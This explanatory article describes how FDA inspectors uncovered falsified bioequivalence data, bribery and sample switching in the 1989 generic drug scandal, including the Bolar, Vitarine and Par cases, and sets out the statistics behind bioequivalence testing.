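# How FDA inspections exposed falsified data in the 1989 generic drug scandal and at Ranbaxy

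## How the FDA checks what a generic drug maker reports

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines may be sold in the United States, and it relies almost entirely on tests that manufacturers run themselves or pay a laboratory to run. Makers of generic drugs, which are copies of medicines already on the market, win approval this way. This arrangement failed on a large scale twice. In the late 1980s, investigators caught several American generic companies inventing test data and bribing FDA officials. From 2005, the FDA uncovered false data at Ranbaxy, then India's largest drug maker. Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to seven federal criminal counts in May 2013 and agreed to pay $500 million, as the journalist Katherine Eban reported in *Dirty medicine* (2013).

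Both cases raise the question of whether a visiting inspector can tell when the safety evidence a company writes for its own product is false. Inspectors have not always been able to. The FDA made seven pre-approval inspections (visits to check a plant against its application) of another generic company, Able Laboratories, and found no falsification. According to McDowall, in *Do You Understand FDA’s Updated Approach to Pre-Approval Inspections?*, the fraud came to light in 2005 after a whistle-blower in the company's quality-control laboratory went to the local FDA office. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence, because developers run and report many of the safety tests on their own models. In the drug cases, the answer depends on what a company sends to the FDA and what it keeps at the plant.

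### The application and the prize for filing first

Congress created the modern generic industry with the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984. *Bioequivalence* (Carpenter and Tobbell, 2011) describes the law as a bargain in which brand-name companies got longer patents and generic companies got a shorter route to approval. That route is the generic drug application, formally an Abbreviated New Drug Application (ANDA). The applicant does not repeat the clinical trials that showed the original medicine to be safe and effective. It must show that its copy contains the same amount of the same active ingredient in the same form, and that the copy is bioequivalent, meaning it delivers the drug into the blood at the same rate and to the same extent as the brand. It must also show that the label is adequate and that the plant follows good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally binding rules on how companies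 make, test and document drugs.

*Comparing Generic and Innovator Drugs* (Davit, Nwakama and colleagues, 2009), a review by FDA staff, states the assumption behind the shortcut: if an ingredient is safe and effective once it reaches the bloodstream, any product that produces the same blood levels will have the same effect. Most bioequivalence tests enrol only 24 to 36 people. For many generics, this test is the only human evidence about the copy itself, so if the company faked it, nothing else in the file can replace it.

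The Act also gave the first company to successfully challenge a brand's patent six months of sales without other generic competitors. Eban reports that the company could charge up to 80% of the brand's price during those months, and that the price fell to about 5% once rivals entered. Executives camped in the FDA's parking lot to file their papers first. Ranbaxy took in $600 million from its copy of the cholesterol drug Lipitor in the first six months. A company in such a race loses money whenever it has to repeat a failed test, so the pressure is greatest on tests that take time.

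### From exhibit batch to commercial production

A generic drug maker produces an exhibit batch to support its application, tests it, and submits the results. This batch can be much smaller than the batches the company later sells. The FDA's *Filing Review of Abbreviated New Drug Applications* (2023) recommends that a commercial batch be no more than ten times the size of the exhibit batch, so 100,000 test tablets could support production runs of a million. The company also sends the FDA a copy of the executed batch record, which contains the manufacturing instructions as workers filled them in and a reconciliation of the materials used against the product made.

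Some of the tablets go to a clinic for the bioequivalence test, where volunteers take the generic and the brand-name drug on separate occasions. The test produces records of lot numbers, dosing, and the time of each blood draw, along with files from the instruments that measured the drug in the blood. The tester must also keep samples of both products for five years so that a chemist can later check what the volunteers took.

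Other tablets from the same batch go into stability tests. The company stores them under set conditions and analyses some at fixed intervals to learn how long the drug stays within its limits. The results support the expiry date on the package. The company should have dated storage logs, analysts' notebooks and instrument traces to back them up. The dates matter as much as the measurements, because a three-month result is invalid if the tablets were stored for only a week. False dates became part of the case against Ranbaxy.

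After approval, the company begins commercial production and keeps a new batch record for every batch. Patients take tablets from these batches, which no volunteer has tested. The volunteers' test results apply to these tablets only if the commercial batches match the exhibit batch and the volunteers really took tablets from the exhibit batch. If a company switches the samples, as some did in the 1980s, the laboratory can measure everything correctly and still report results for the wrong product.

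Good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules exist partly so that the figures in a report can be traced to the raw data, the first record of each measurement. The journalist Katherine Eban visited a contract laboratory in Edison, New Jersey, that took several steps to protect its raw data. Analysts wrote results in black ink, checkers verified them in red, and the laboratory banned correction fluid and threw no data away.

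### The arithmetic of bioequivalence

In the usual design, each volunteer takes both products, in random order, so that the two can be compared in the same person. Under the FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026), volunteers fast for at least eight hours, swallow one product with a glass of water, and give 12 to 18 blood samples, including one before the dose. They take the other product after a gap long enough for the first to leave the body.

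Two numbers summarise each person's response. One is the peak concentration, written Cmax. The other is the area under the curve of concentration against time (AUC), which measures total exposure to the drug. Statisticians work with logarithms of these numbers, because the influences on blood levels multiply rather than add. For *n* volunteers, with T for the copy and R for the brand:

ratio = exp[(sum of ln T − sum of ln R) / *n*]

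The whole 90% confidence interval for the ratio, a range that allows for chance variation, must lie between 80% and 125%. FDA medical experts had judged that for most drugs a 20% difference in blood levels is not clinically significant. Davit and colleagues explain that the lower limit is 80% because the copy may not fall more than 20% below the brand. The upper limit is 125%, the reciprocal of 80%, because the brand may not fall more than 20% below the copy.

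In an invented study of 24 people, each person's response to the same drug varies by about 20% from one dose to the next. The brand's average AUC is 500 units and the copy's is 480, so the ratio is 0.96 and its logarithm is −0.041. With this much variation, the standard error is about 0.057. Multiplying it by 1.717, the value from statistical tables for a study of this size, gives a margin of 0.098 on either side. The interval on the log scale runs from −0.139 to 0.057, which converts back to 87.0% and 105.9%. The copy passes on AUC but would also have to pass on Cmax.

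| Product compared with the brand | Average AUC (brand: 500) | Ratio | 90% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close copy | 480 | 96% | 87.0–105.9% | Pass |
| Weaker copy | 440 | 88% | 79.8–97.1% | Fail |
| The brand itself | 500 | 100% | 90.6–110.3% | Pass |

The weaker copy fails because the lower end of its interval falls below the lower limit, even though 88% is well within the limits. The FDA therefore does not let generics differ from brands by 20 or 25%, contrary to common belief.

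The last row shows how much a cheat improves the chance of passing by substituting the brand-name drug for the copy. Both sets of blood samples then come from the same product, so the true ratio is exactly 100% and the measured ratio differs from it only by chance. In a study of this size, a copy with a true ratio of 88% would pass on AUC about half the time, whereas the brand-name drug tested against itself would pass more than nine times in ten. However, Schall and Endrenyi (2010) note in *Bioequivalence* that a drug whose absorption varies a great deal may fail even against itself.

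A reviewer could not treat a ratio near 1 as a warning sign, because honestly tested copies produce it too. Davit and colleagues collected 2,070 studies behind generics approved from 1996 to 2007 and found an average ratio of 1.00 for both measures. In nearly 98% of the studies, the copy's AUC was within 10% of the brand's. These findings are limited because they cover only studies that passed. Until July 2009, companies did not have to submit failed studies, so a company could run several and submit only one that passed.

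The FDA introduced the 90% interval and the 80–125% range as its recommended standard in July 1992, after the first scandal, according to its *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001). In the early years of the generic programme, its statisticians had tested whether the two products differed significantly. This was a weaker safeguard, because a large difference could pass if the data were noisy enough to hide it. They later also required studies to have enough statistical power. The agency issued new statistical guidance in May 2026 and still uses the range of 80.00% to 125.00% for most drugs.

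### What headquarters sees and what an inspector sees

Reviewers at FDA headquarters work from what the company chooses to submit, which has long troubled them. In 1970 an FDA statistician, Walter Sloboda, declined to evaluate a bioequivalence submission from Zenith Laboratories, a New Jersey generic maker. Carpenter and Tobbell quote his list of defects, including missing data, no account of how the study assigned treatments, and no copies of the original laboratory analyses.

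Companies now submit much more data than they used to. Besides summary tables, they report the drug concentration for each volunteer at each time point, so reviewers can redo the statistics. Reviewers may catch a wrong calculation or a pattern too regular to be real. But the company still compiles these figures from its own laboratory records, and even a perfect set of concentrations doesn't show whether the blood came from someone who had taken the generic.

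Gary Buehler, who ran the FDA's generic drugs office for ten years and co-wrote the review of 2,070 studies, said in December 2009 that the system needs ethical applicants. Eban quotes him as saying that without them "the whole house of cards will fall down."

One task of a pre-approval inspection is checking raw data at the plant to establish that the submitted data are accurate, complete and reliable (Pai, 2019). The inspector can compare a notebook with the table in the application, or a batch record with the stock of ingredients the plant received. The inspector can also check storage logs to see whether stability samples were in the chamber on the dates the company gave. A chemist can analyse the retained tablets.

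In nearly all of these checks, the inspector looks for two records that disagree. This works well when a company has altered its report but left the original records alone. If the company has also forged the originals to match, the inspector will find much less, unless a physical sample or an employee contradicts the records.

### From arrival to warning letter

An inspection may be routine or for-cause, meaning that the FDA ordered it because of a specific suspicion. When Eban was writing in 2013, visits to American plants came unannounced and could last six weeks, while foreign plants might have weeks of notice before a visit of less than one week. When inspectors arrive, they show their credentials and give the person in charge a written notice. They then tour the plant, question staff, choose batches and ask for the records behind them. They can copy documents and collect samples. Because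 they have limited time and thousands of records to examine, what they find depends largely on which batches they choose.

At the end of an inspection, the investigators meet the company's managers. If they have seen conditions that they judge may violate the law, they hand over a Form 483, which lists their observations. The FDA trains investigators to make each observation clear, specific and significant. Some investigators raise lesser problems only in conversation at this meeting, according to FDA Law Blog's *Don’t Just Say “We’ll Fix It”*. An observation need not accuse anyone of fraud. For example, it might record that a laboratory could not produce the raw data for a result, which could mean either that the data were misfiled or that the result was made up.

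A Form 483 gives the inspectors' view, before the agency has reached its own. The company doesn't have to answer, but the FDA recommends a written reply within 15 business days. A late reply will not ordinarily delay further action, as Hogan Lovells' *FDA issues guidance on responding to Form 483 observations* points out. Agency staff review the inspectors' findings and any reply. If they conclude that the violations are significant, the FDA can send a warning letter, which formally notifies the company that the agency expects correction. Neither document withdraws an approval or takes a drug off the market, and the company can keep selling while it disputes either one.

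## Bribes and switched samples, 1984 to 1989

These checks work only if the FDA's own staff are honest. In the 1980s at least four employees of its Division of Generic Drugs took money or gifts from companies with applications under review there. Charles Chang, a chemist who headed one of the division's four chemistry branches, took the most. In the same years two drug makers, Vitarine and Bolar, won approval for copies of a blood-pressure medicine by sending the brand-name product to the testing laboratory in place of their own. A competitor's complaint about favouritism led investigators to the bribes, and they discovered the false tests as they widened their inquiry.

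### Suspicions around 1980

James Ritz investigated misconduct by FDA employees from 1976 to 1990. In an oral history for the FDA (2001), he recalled that his unit had looked into allegations about the generic drugs division around 1980. The names of Chang and the division's director, Marvin Seife, both came up. Ritz had no doubt that the reviewers and the companies were too close. Chang's former college professor, for example, was an industry scientist who later helped set up a generic company, Quantum Pharmics. Ritz said the agency "just kind of glossed over it".

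Ritz was speaking from memory some twenty years later, but a report in the trade newsletter Pink Sheet supports part of the story. It said that in 1980 the FDA admonished Seife for having lunch with company representatives three or four times a week, and that Seife agreed in a lawyer's letter to stop accepting meals. Seife later said the lunches were a way of teaching a young industry to write good applications, and called the inquiry revenge for testimony to Congress that had criticised the agency. Seife stayed on as director until 1989.

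The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 then brought in many more applications. Ritz thought budget and staff cuts under the Reagan administration, and pressure to approve generics, had left the FDA unable to provide close oversight.

### How a branch chief could favour a company

The division's rule was first in, first out. According to Mylan, the competitor that complained, the first application to pass the labelling, bioequivalence and chemistry reviews would receive the first approval (Judge Ramsey, 1991, *Mylan Laboratories, Inc. v. AKZO, NV*). Mylan also said that the first company on the market filled everyone's initial orders and usually kept a large share of sales after others entered.

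Chang could change a company's place in the queue without altering its file. Chemists worked at different speeds, and according to Ritz, Chang and others gave certain companies' applications to the fast reviewers and left the rest to the slow ones. They also took files out of order. A file with a slow chemist looked like any other delayed file, so a company that lost out might suspect favouritism but had no document to prove it. The Office of Inspector General at HHS, the FDA's parent department, later described the same abuse in its *Follow-up Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Generic Drug Management Information* (1992), which said certain employees had "willfully manipulated the application review process" to favour particular firms.

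### Mylan's complaint

Mylan Laboratories, a large generic maker in Pittsburgh, was one of the companies that waited. In 1989 its chief executive, Roy McKnight, gave an account that the Pink Sheet reported. He said Mylan first took its concerns to Seife, who "steadfastly refused" to intervene and grew hostile. In March 1987 a former FDA reviewer told the company that other firms were paying for fast approvals and that people in the division were deliberately holding up Mylan's files. A few weeks later Mylan confirmed a rumour that Chang had openly declared his hostility to the company in a meeting.

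Mylan had only a tip from a former employee, so it hired a private investigator. On collection nights the investigator took Chang's rubbish, searched it, and returned it before the lorry came. The rubbish contained signs that American Therapeutics, a generic company in New York State, had given Chang furniture and a free trip, according to the Associated Press' *Generic Drug Industry Still Facing Fallout Of Probe* (1992). Gary Jordan, who prosecuted Chang, told the Associated Press that the case would have been hard to bring if Chang had been more careful about throwing things away.

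Recollections differ about what the FDA did next. A former official who dealt with Congress for the generic drugs office, writing for Lachman Consultants, remembered that the agency would not investigate without proof, and that the evidence from the rubbish then set off a wide inquiry. Ritz recalled that someone acting for Mylan contacted headquarters, and that John Reed, the head of internal investigations, insisted on dealing with that person alone. Ritz and his colleagues, whose job was to investigate such matters, never learned what passed between the two. By his account, the information circulated among other officials but nobody acted, and the complainants lost patience and went to Congress.

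There they found John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who chaired the oversight subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Ritz recalled that Congress came down hard on the FDA, and the department's inspector general was soon running a criminal investigation. Agents searched Chang's home on 18 July 1988. Within two weeks Chang had agreed to plead guilty and help prosecutors.

That help included wearing a hidden microphone. It recorded Raj Matkari, an executive at Pharmaceutical Basics, making admissions about a $2,000 payment, and Dilip Shah, the president of Quad Pharmaceuticals, offering to send Chang's son to college. Chang later visited Shah in Indianapolis, and Shah discovered the microphone while driving him back to the airport. Chang's lawyer told the court that Chang had lost sight of the agents following them, panicked, and jumped from the moving car, according to the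 Pink Sheet's *Former FDA Chemist Chang Gets One-Year Work Release*.

### The payments and what they bought

Chang received almost $78,000 in all. Shah gave $23,000 of it in cash, and American Therapeutics provided benefits worth $25,000. More than $25,000 came from people whom prosecutors had not yet named when Judge John Hargrove sentenced Chang in October 1989. One of them may have been Kun Chae Bae, the founder of My-K Laboratories. The Pink Sheet's *My-K Labs' founder Kun Chae Bae* reported that Bae pleaded guilty in April 1990 to paying Chang $30,000.

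Most penalties were light. Several defendants got work release, which lets a prisoner go out to a job. Matkari, the first defendant sentenced, received probation, community service and a fine equal to the bribe.

| Person | Position | Illegal payments | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Chang | FDA branch chief | Took almost $78,000 | One year's work release, $10,000 fine |
| David Brancato and Walter Kletch | FDA review chemists | Took money or gifts from company executives | 30 days' work release each |
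| Jan Sturm | FDA consumer safety officer, later at Quad | Took $20,000 from Vegesna | 60 days' work release, $5,000 fine |
| Dilip Shah | President of Quad, a subsidiary of Par | Paid $32,000 to Chang, Brancato and Kletch | 60 days' work release, $250,000 fine |
| Ashok Patel | Senior vice-president of Par | Paid $3,500 to Chang and Brancato | One-year suspended sentence, $150,000 fine |
| Raju Vegesna | President of American Therapeutics | Paid over $60,000 to four employees of the division | Two years in prison |
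| Mohammed Azeem | Consultant to American Therapeutics | Paid thousands of dollars to five or six FDA employees | Six months in prison |

Vegesna got the court's permission to visit India before starting the sentence but had not returned by the end of October 1990, when prosecutors requested an arrest warrant. In January 1990 Judge Hargrove also fined Quad $250,000 and Par $150,000, partly to assure honest competitors that the two companies had gained nothing by cheating, according to the Pink Sheet's *Par/Quad Fined Over $400,000 for Illegal Gratuities Paid by Former Execs*.

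Some reviewers refused bribes. Ritz described how a company representative walked into a reviewer's office, dropped an envelope on the desk and left. The reviewer found $20,000 inside, reported it immediately, and years later still shook when the subject came up.

Prosecutors charged most of the defendants with giving or taking an illegal gratuity, meaning something of value that an official receives because of an official act. They did not have to show that the payment changed a decision, and in Patel's case they had no evidence that it had. The judge compared Patel's money to insurance, because he paid to have a friend in the division so that nobody would hide Par's applications. Patel later argued that he should not be banned from the industry for life because no favour had been proven. The FDA rejected this argument in *Ashok Patel; Denial of Hearing and Final Debarment Order* (1994),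 on the ground that paying for such insurance was reason enough for the ban.

A lunch in December 1987 shows the kind of help companies wanted. Bae testified that he complained to Seife over the meal about a reviewer who was delaying a change to one of My-K's approved drugs, and that Seife agreed to look into it. The FDA approved the change thirteen days later. Bae had also offered to pay for lobbying in favour of a reorganisation that could have raised Seife's standing at the agency. Seife admitted letting Bae pay for lunch but said he had been uncomfortable and left ten minutes after the drug came up. Bae was testifying under a plea agreement, and the approval might have been due anyway. Even by Bae's account, Seife did no more than speed up a delayed review.

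A bribed chemist could do little for a product that had failed its bioequivalence test in humans, because Chang's branch reviewed chemistry while a separate FDA division reviewed bioequivalence, using figures from an outside laboratory. Chang could perhaps have overlooked faults in the chemistry, but Judge Hargrove saw no evidence that Chang had helped unsafe drugs reach the market. Mylan sued its competitors, but Judge Frederic Smalkin dismissed the case in December 1992 because Mylan had offered no facts to show that their products were not bioequivalent, according to the Pink Sheet's *Mylan Antitrust/RICO Complaint Against Generic Competitors, FDAers Dismissed*.

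So a company whose copy did not work had to cheat before any figures reached the FDA. The two frauds also left different evidence. If a company paid bribes for faster approval, its application might have been entirely truthful, and an inspector could have compared every figure with the plant's records and found nothing wrong. The evidence of bribery was in the order of approvals and in Chang's dustbin. A company that switched its samples sent in real measurements of the wrong product. To catch it, someone had to look at the capsules, find a mistake in the manufacturing records, or hear about the switch from someone who knew.

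Dingell's staff first investigated the FDA's reviewers. They learned about the companies' role from Seife, who began talking to the staff and testified in closed session in May 1989. Until then, staff member David Nelson said, "we saw this as largely an FDA problem, not an industry problem." The FDA removed Seife as director nine days after he testified. Dingell praised Seife's help in 1990, but in October of that year a jury convicted Seife of perjury for denying to investigators that he had accepted meals from companies.

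### Brand-name drug in generic capsules

Vitarine and Bolar both claimed to have copied Dyazide, SmithKline's blood-pressure medicine, which was difficult to manufacture. The bioequivalence test was so hard to pass that Dingell suggested relaxing it. In a January 1990 letter reported by the Pink Sheet, he proposed that the FDA accept a copy whose absorption fell within the range of two separate SmithKline lots. By then, both companies had already cheated on the test by switching samples.

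Vitarine, a New York company, put SmithKline's Dyazide in its own capsules and sent them to be tested as its generic, so the laboratory compared Dyazide with itself, according to Citeline's *Par's Generic Version of Maxzide Recalled July 24*. Vitarine admitted the substitution in 1989 and recalled its product. Two of its executives portrayed the company as a victim of former employees, chiefly Steven Colton, who had run research and development. Colton received 27 months in prison for false statements and for swapping six brand-name drugs into tests, according to the Pink Sheet's *Bolar, Vitarine and Execs Raisfeld and Jordan Indicted*. Colton's deception may explain how the practice began, but nobody else at Vitarine stopped it over six products. The company pleaded guilty in 1992 to shipping adulterated drugs and paid a $2 million fine.

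Bolar was a bigger company, which Ritz called the flagship of the generic industry. It hired PharmaKinetics, a contract laboratory in Baltimore, to test its version of Dyazide in late 1986. Bolar's staff had emptied brand-name capsules into Bolar shells, and nobody at the laboratory knew. The FDA approved the product in August 1987. Bolar sold $140 million worth of it before a recall in February 1990, according to the Pink Sheet's *Bolar Former Exec VP Rivers Faces Possible $1 Mil. Fine*.

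PharmaKinetics already had good reason to be wary of Bolar. In 1982 Bolar sent it four batches of tablets, supposedly a generic version of the psychiatric drug Mellaril. The laboratory's staff thought the tablets looked like Mellaril itself, so they refused to run the test and wrote to Bolar to explain why. Bolar then supplied tablets that seemed genuine, the laboratory tested those, and the FDA approved the drug. FDA officials found the letter only in 1989, while investigating the wider scandal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2nd Generic Drug-Switching Case Reported* (1989). An FDA spokesman said the product on sale was "the real thing", so the check had worked for patients in that case. But for seven years only the laboratory and Bolar knew about the warning, and during that time the laboratory accepted Bolar's disguised Dyazide.

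The laboratory probably kept silent partly for financial reasons. By the time of the Dyazide case, Bolar's products accounted for more than half of its business, according to the Pink Sheet's *Former PharmaKinetics Exec Perkal Sentenced to Four Months Home Detention*. The laboratory could turn away a suspicious batch of tablets and keep Bolar as a client, but reporting Bolar to the FDA might have ruined the laboratory.

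### The swap of June 1989

On 23 June 1989 Mark Perkal, a founder of PharmaKinetics and its chief scientist, heard that Vitarine had switched its Dyazide samples. Perkal got out the capsules the laboratory had kept from Bolar's test and saw that they were closer in colour to SmithKline's product than to Bolar's. The Pink Sheet's *PharmaKinetics Former Chief Scientist Perkal Pleads Guilty* recounted the events of the following week from the statement of facts that accompanied his guilty plea two years later.

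The laboratory's chief executive telephoned Bolar on 26 June and then left for Germany on business. The next day Bolar's president, Robert Shulman, and its executive vice-president, Jack Rivers, arrived in Baltimore. They admitted the substitution to Perkal and asked to replace the capsules with real Bolar ones before the FDA could collect them. Perkal refused several times. The visitors threatened to take away their business, leave existing bills unpaid, and make sure that if Bolar went down, the laboratory did too. Perkal said he would consider it only after talking to his rabbi, so all three flew to New York. The rabbi concluded that Bolar would not give up, and advised Perkal to take as little part in the exchange as possible if he allowed it. One of the Bolar executives swapped the capsules on 28 June, and FDA investigators collected the capsules on 30 June.

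Perkal had recognised the fraud from the colour alone. Two days after the swap, the FDA collected genuine Bolar capsules, from which its chemists could learn nothing about what the volunteers had swallowed in 1986. In 1989 the laboratory that Bolar was paying held the evidence, and Bolar learned of the danger before the FDA reached the samples. The agency later wrote rules for keeping such samples. On 6 July that same summer, a Par employee also replaced a sample that an FDA investigator had asked to examine with a different one.

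### What Bolar's own records gave away

FDA investigators still had Bolar's careless paperwork. The application included a batch record for the lot that Bolar said it had sent for testing. By the company's own dates, the raw materials for that lot arrived after Bolar had supposedly used them. Bolar answered that an earlier, handwritten record listed different raw materials, but that record was one page long and left out many production steps. The Pink Sheet, citing the FDA's notice of November 1989, reported that an employee had typed the five-page record in the application some time after the batch was made, and that two colleagues had filled in sections and backdated it.

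The FDA could not tell from these papers whether the lot had ever gone to PharmaKinetics, but it did not need to know that to propose withdrawing the approval. Its grounds were that the application contained untrue statements and that, without reliable data, nobody had shown the drug to be effective. The agency told Bolar of its plan in late August 1989 and lowered the drug's equivalence rating in October, but the recall did not come until February 1990, nearly eight months after Perkal had looked at the capsules.

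Proof of the swap had to come from people who had taken part in the cover-up. Perkal wrote a false memorandum about his dealings with Bolar, which went to the FDA, Dingell's subcommittee and the grand jury, and he kept the secret through eight government inquiries. He came forward in December 1990, once it was clear that prosecutors would indict Shulman and Rivers. Perkal's lawyer blamed the silence on Shulman's threats against Perkal and his family. Judge Hargrove thought Perkal had mostly feared financial ruin and gave him four months of home detention. Rivers went to prison for four years, and Bolar pleaded guilty to 20 counts and agreed to pay a $10 million fine.

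Bolar had also tried to remove evidence from its own files. A senior officer persuaded Juan Rodriguez, a product development manager, to rewrite a personal notebook and leave out every mention of one lot of the drug from January 1987. The original notebook no longer exists, but Rodriguez had copied it first and gave the copy to the government.

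## Inspectors go through the generic industry, 1989 to 1991

Until 1989 the FDA approved generic drugs mainly by reading what companies sent it. Its commissioner, Frank Young, told reporters that August that the Hatch-Waxman Act had limited the agency to a "paper review", according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Com. Young Is Fighting Public Perception of "Weak" Agency, Ineffective Management*. By then FDA inspectors had begun visiting plants and comparing at least three applications per visit with the company's own records, according to Pink Sheet's *Superpharm Bio Sample Switch Alleged*. By mid-November they had checked about 380 applications, nearly 12% of those the inspected companies held.

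The FDA began in April and May with for-cause inspections of twelve companies it suspected of violations. In September it began inspecting twenty more, which it picked because they held many applications. Meanwhile, its laboratories tested samples of the thirty most prescribed generic drugs.

| What the FDA checked | Why it chose them | What it reported in 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 companies | Suspected violations | September: problems at 10, none at 2 |
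| 20 companies | Many generic drug applications | November: clear fraud at 1, with checks complete at only 8 |
| 30 drugs, 76% of the generic market | Most prescribed | November: 27 of about 2,500 samples failed |

The campaign was the closest thing to an experiment on what inspectors can find. They had a lead at the first twelve companies but not at most of the next twenty, and informants and prosecutors later uncovered some of what the inspectors had missed.

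### Ten of twelve suspects

Paul Vogel, deputy director of the FDA's generic drug compliance staff, gave the first results to Dingell's subcommittee on 11 September 1989. Only Able Laboratories and Zenith Laboratories had avoided serious criticism. Inspectors had little to examine at either company. Able made a single generic drug, and Zenith was just emerging from bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Only 2 of 12 Generic Drug Makers Found Free of Problems*.

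The problems at the other ten ranged from missing paperwork to fraud. One company had changed how it processed the active ingredient of an epilepsy drug without asking the FDA. The change affected how the drug dissolved, so patients might have absorbed too little, and the company had not looked into the effect. Superpharm, of Long Island, had sent the FDA results from a dissolution test, which measures how quickly a tablet releases its drug in the laboratory. Vogel testified that the tablets tested were the brand-name product.

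### Making sense of the November figures

Young reported on both groups of companies on 17 November, and press accounts of his report seem to disagree. The Los Angeles Times' *Report on Generic Drug Firms Finds Fraud but No 'Poison Pills'* said that at least seven of the twenty leading companies showed signs of fraud or serious manufacturing flaws. The Pink Sheet named only three: Quantum Pharmics for fraud, and Watson Laboratories and Pharmaceutical Basics for violations of good manufacturing practice.

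Most of the gap comes from suspicions that the FDA had not yet confirmed. It had finished with eight of the twenty companies. Four of them, including Mylan and Mutual Pharmaceutical, had no serious problems. Of the other four, Quantum had committed fraud, and three that the FDA did not name showed signs of it. Adding Watson and Pharmaceutical Basics to those other four makes six, and neither account includes a seventh.

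The suspected group had changed too, and Young now spoke of eleven companies instead of twelve. Four had committed fraud and eight had other problems, so at least one company was in both counts. Watson and Pharmaceutical Basics had been on the September list of suspects but appeared among the twenty leading companies in November, which suggests the FDA had moved companies between groups. By then the suspects had recalled 54 products and the twenty had recalled another 35.

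Ritz, who joined the criminal task force in Baltimore in 1991, remembered a much worse result. When the interviewer for his FDA oral history asked how many of the thirty companies had problems, Ritz said, "Every one of them," but added that he could not say whether there was clear fraud at every one.

Company statements from October 1989 contradict him, unless he was counting very small faults. Barr Laboratories said its inspection report was six lines long. According to the Pink Sheet, Lederle said inspectors had found no violations at its generic plant and had left no Form 483. Biocraft Laboratories received six observations. One was that it did not regularly check the accuracy of its outside laboratories by sending them spiked samples, whose contents the sender already knows.

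Ritz also knew of later discoveries. By June 1990 the FDA had found false or conflicting information in applications from two more of the twenty leading companies, Chelsea Laboratories and Interpharm. This raised the number caught from one to three in seven months, and Mutual was eventually caught too.

### What tests of the drugs could show

Only 1.1% of the samples failed to meet their specifications in laboratory tests, about the same rate as in the FDA's surveys of brand-name and generic drugs over the previous five years. Young told Congress that the thirty leading drugs were safe "at least as far as we have looked".

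The FDA then tested 24 drugs whose effective dose is close to a harmful one, analysing samples from 429 batches made by 73 generic and brand-name manufacturers. Five batches failed, all of them the asthma medicine aminophylline, according to Pink Sheet's *Narrow Therapeutic Range Drugs Audited by FDA*. They contained the wrong amount of a stabilising ingredient.

These tests were good evidence of what the tablets contained, but they could not show whether a company had told the truth in its application. FDA chemists found that some of Quantum's tablets of nystatin, an antifungal medicine, had less than 90% of the labelled strength. Inspectors comparing records found untrue statements and omissions in the applications for 25 other Quantum products, and the agency moved to withdraw those approvals. A Quantum spokesman said the false information appeared to date from before American Home Products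 bought the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Seeks Removal of 2 Dozen Generic Drugs*.

A chemist also could not tell from a tablet's contents how much of the drug would reach a patient's blood. In December 1989, a copy of the cancer drug Megace made by Pharmaceutical Basics turned out not to be equivalent to the brand, apparently because the company had bought its raw material from a different source than for the exhibit batch.

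A company that had not committed fraud could still make dangerous mistakes. On 6 October 1989, Biocraft announced that the FDA had found it free of fraud. The next month it had to recall bottles labelled as chloroquine, a malaria drug, because they contained furosemide, which increases urination.

### Dates, quantities and colours

Inspectors could catch some false records by comparing a company's batch records with its delivery records, without knowing how the drug worked. Halsey Drug, a company with a plant in Brooklyn, had applied to sell a combination of two antibiotics, sulfamethoxazole and trimethoprim. Its own records showed that the raw materials for the exhibit batch had arrived after the company had supposedly made it, according to a subcommittee memo reported by the Pink Sheet in December 1990. Halsey withdrew the applications. Bolar had made the same mistake with its copy of Dyazide.

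Par's records also conflicted on quantities. According to them, test samples of Orphengesic, a muscle relaxant, came from a batch of 50,000 tablets, but the raw material records showed enough for only 25,000. Par told the FDA that someone might have falsified the batch record to hide that the company had halved the production run, according to Citeline's *Par's Generic Version of Maxzide Recalled July 24 Due to Sample Switch*. An exhibit batch is supposed to show that a process works on a reasonable scale, so doubling its size in the records made the evidence look stronger than it was.

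R. K. Patel, one of Par's founders, knew that inspectors compared such records. During the inspection he told employees to falsify the inventory card for an antidepressant because it disagreed with the batch record. The subcommittee said the employees refused.

The FDA also collected more than 1,500 samples from three large contract laboratories in the United States and Canada to check whether volunteers had taken the right products. One set came from a test of Interpharm's clonidine, a blood-pressure drug. The 0.3 mg tablets at the laboratory were peach, but the ones Interpharm sold were blue. The company had no record of making a peach batch, yet the containers carried a batch number that its application assigned to blue tablets. The agency announced a recall in June 1990, nearly four years after approving the drug, according to Pharma Intelligence's *Interpharm Recalling Three Strengths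 of Generic Clonidine*.

The tablets at the laboratory were peach, like the brand-name ones, but they may have come from another generic company. The colour proved that the volunteers had not taken Interpharm's tablets, which were blue, but it did not identify the manufacturer. The FDA had approved Interpharm's application in a record 159 days, while Mylan's application for the same drug had taken 925.

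At American Therapeutics, inspectors also found capsules in a bioequivalence sample that bore another manufacturer's marks, although the batch record said they were American Therapeutics' own. The company's lawyer said it had run short of capsule shells and filled some left over from work for Squibb, a brand-name company. That would mean the record was wrong but the test was not fraudulent. The company never sold the product.

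### Rewritten records and hidden ones

Chelsea's falsification was more systematic. Vogel testified that in the mid-to-late 1980s its staff had often rewritten an exhibit batch's manufacturing record before submitting the application, so that it described procedures they had not used. In February 1990 the FDA proposed to withdraw nine of Chelsea's approvals. The company then audited 200 approved and pending applications and gave the results to the agency, which found material rewriting in at least eleven more.

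Chelsea stopped distributing the affected products but refused to recall them, arguing that they were safe, effective and bioequivalent. They may have been, but the FDA had approved them based on a false manufacturing history.

A rewritten record is easiest to expose when an earlier version survives. At Vitarine, a notebook kept by one of Steven Colton's subordinates confirmed that the official batch records were false. In November 1989, Superpharm said it knew of no evidence that it had intentionally submitted false data. It later found several batch records for the same lot number and prepared to withdraw dozens of applications.

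Ritz recalled other companies with "two sets of books": one batch record to show anyone who asked, and the real one, which they kept out of sight. In one case, investigators fitted an employee with a hidden microphone and sent him in to talk about the double records. The owner called an unapproved change to a heart drug "a business decision".

At Par the informal record was a school composition book with a black cover, marked "off-the-record". The lead inspector, Gary Tunkavige, told Congress that it described unauthorised reworking of products and the false re-creation of a batch record. According to one entry, employees had tried to evaporate water from a hydrocortisone cream to raise its strength. Tunkavige also found scrap paper on which staff had written laboratory results before copying them into the official record. This let them leave out failed tests, and an audit of the official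 record would not have revealed the omissions.

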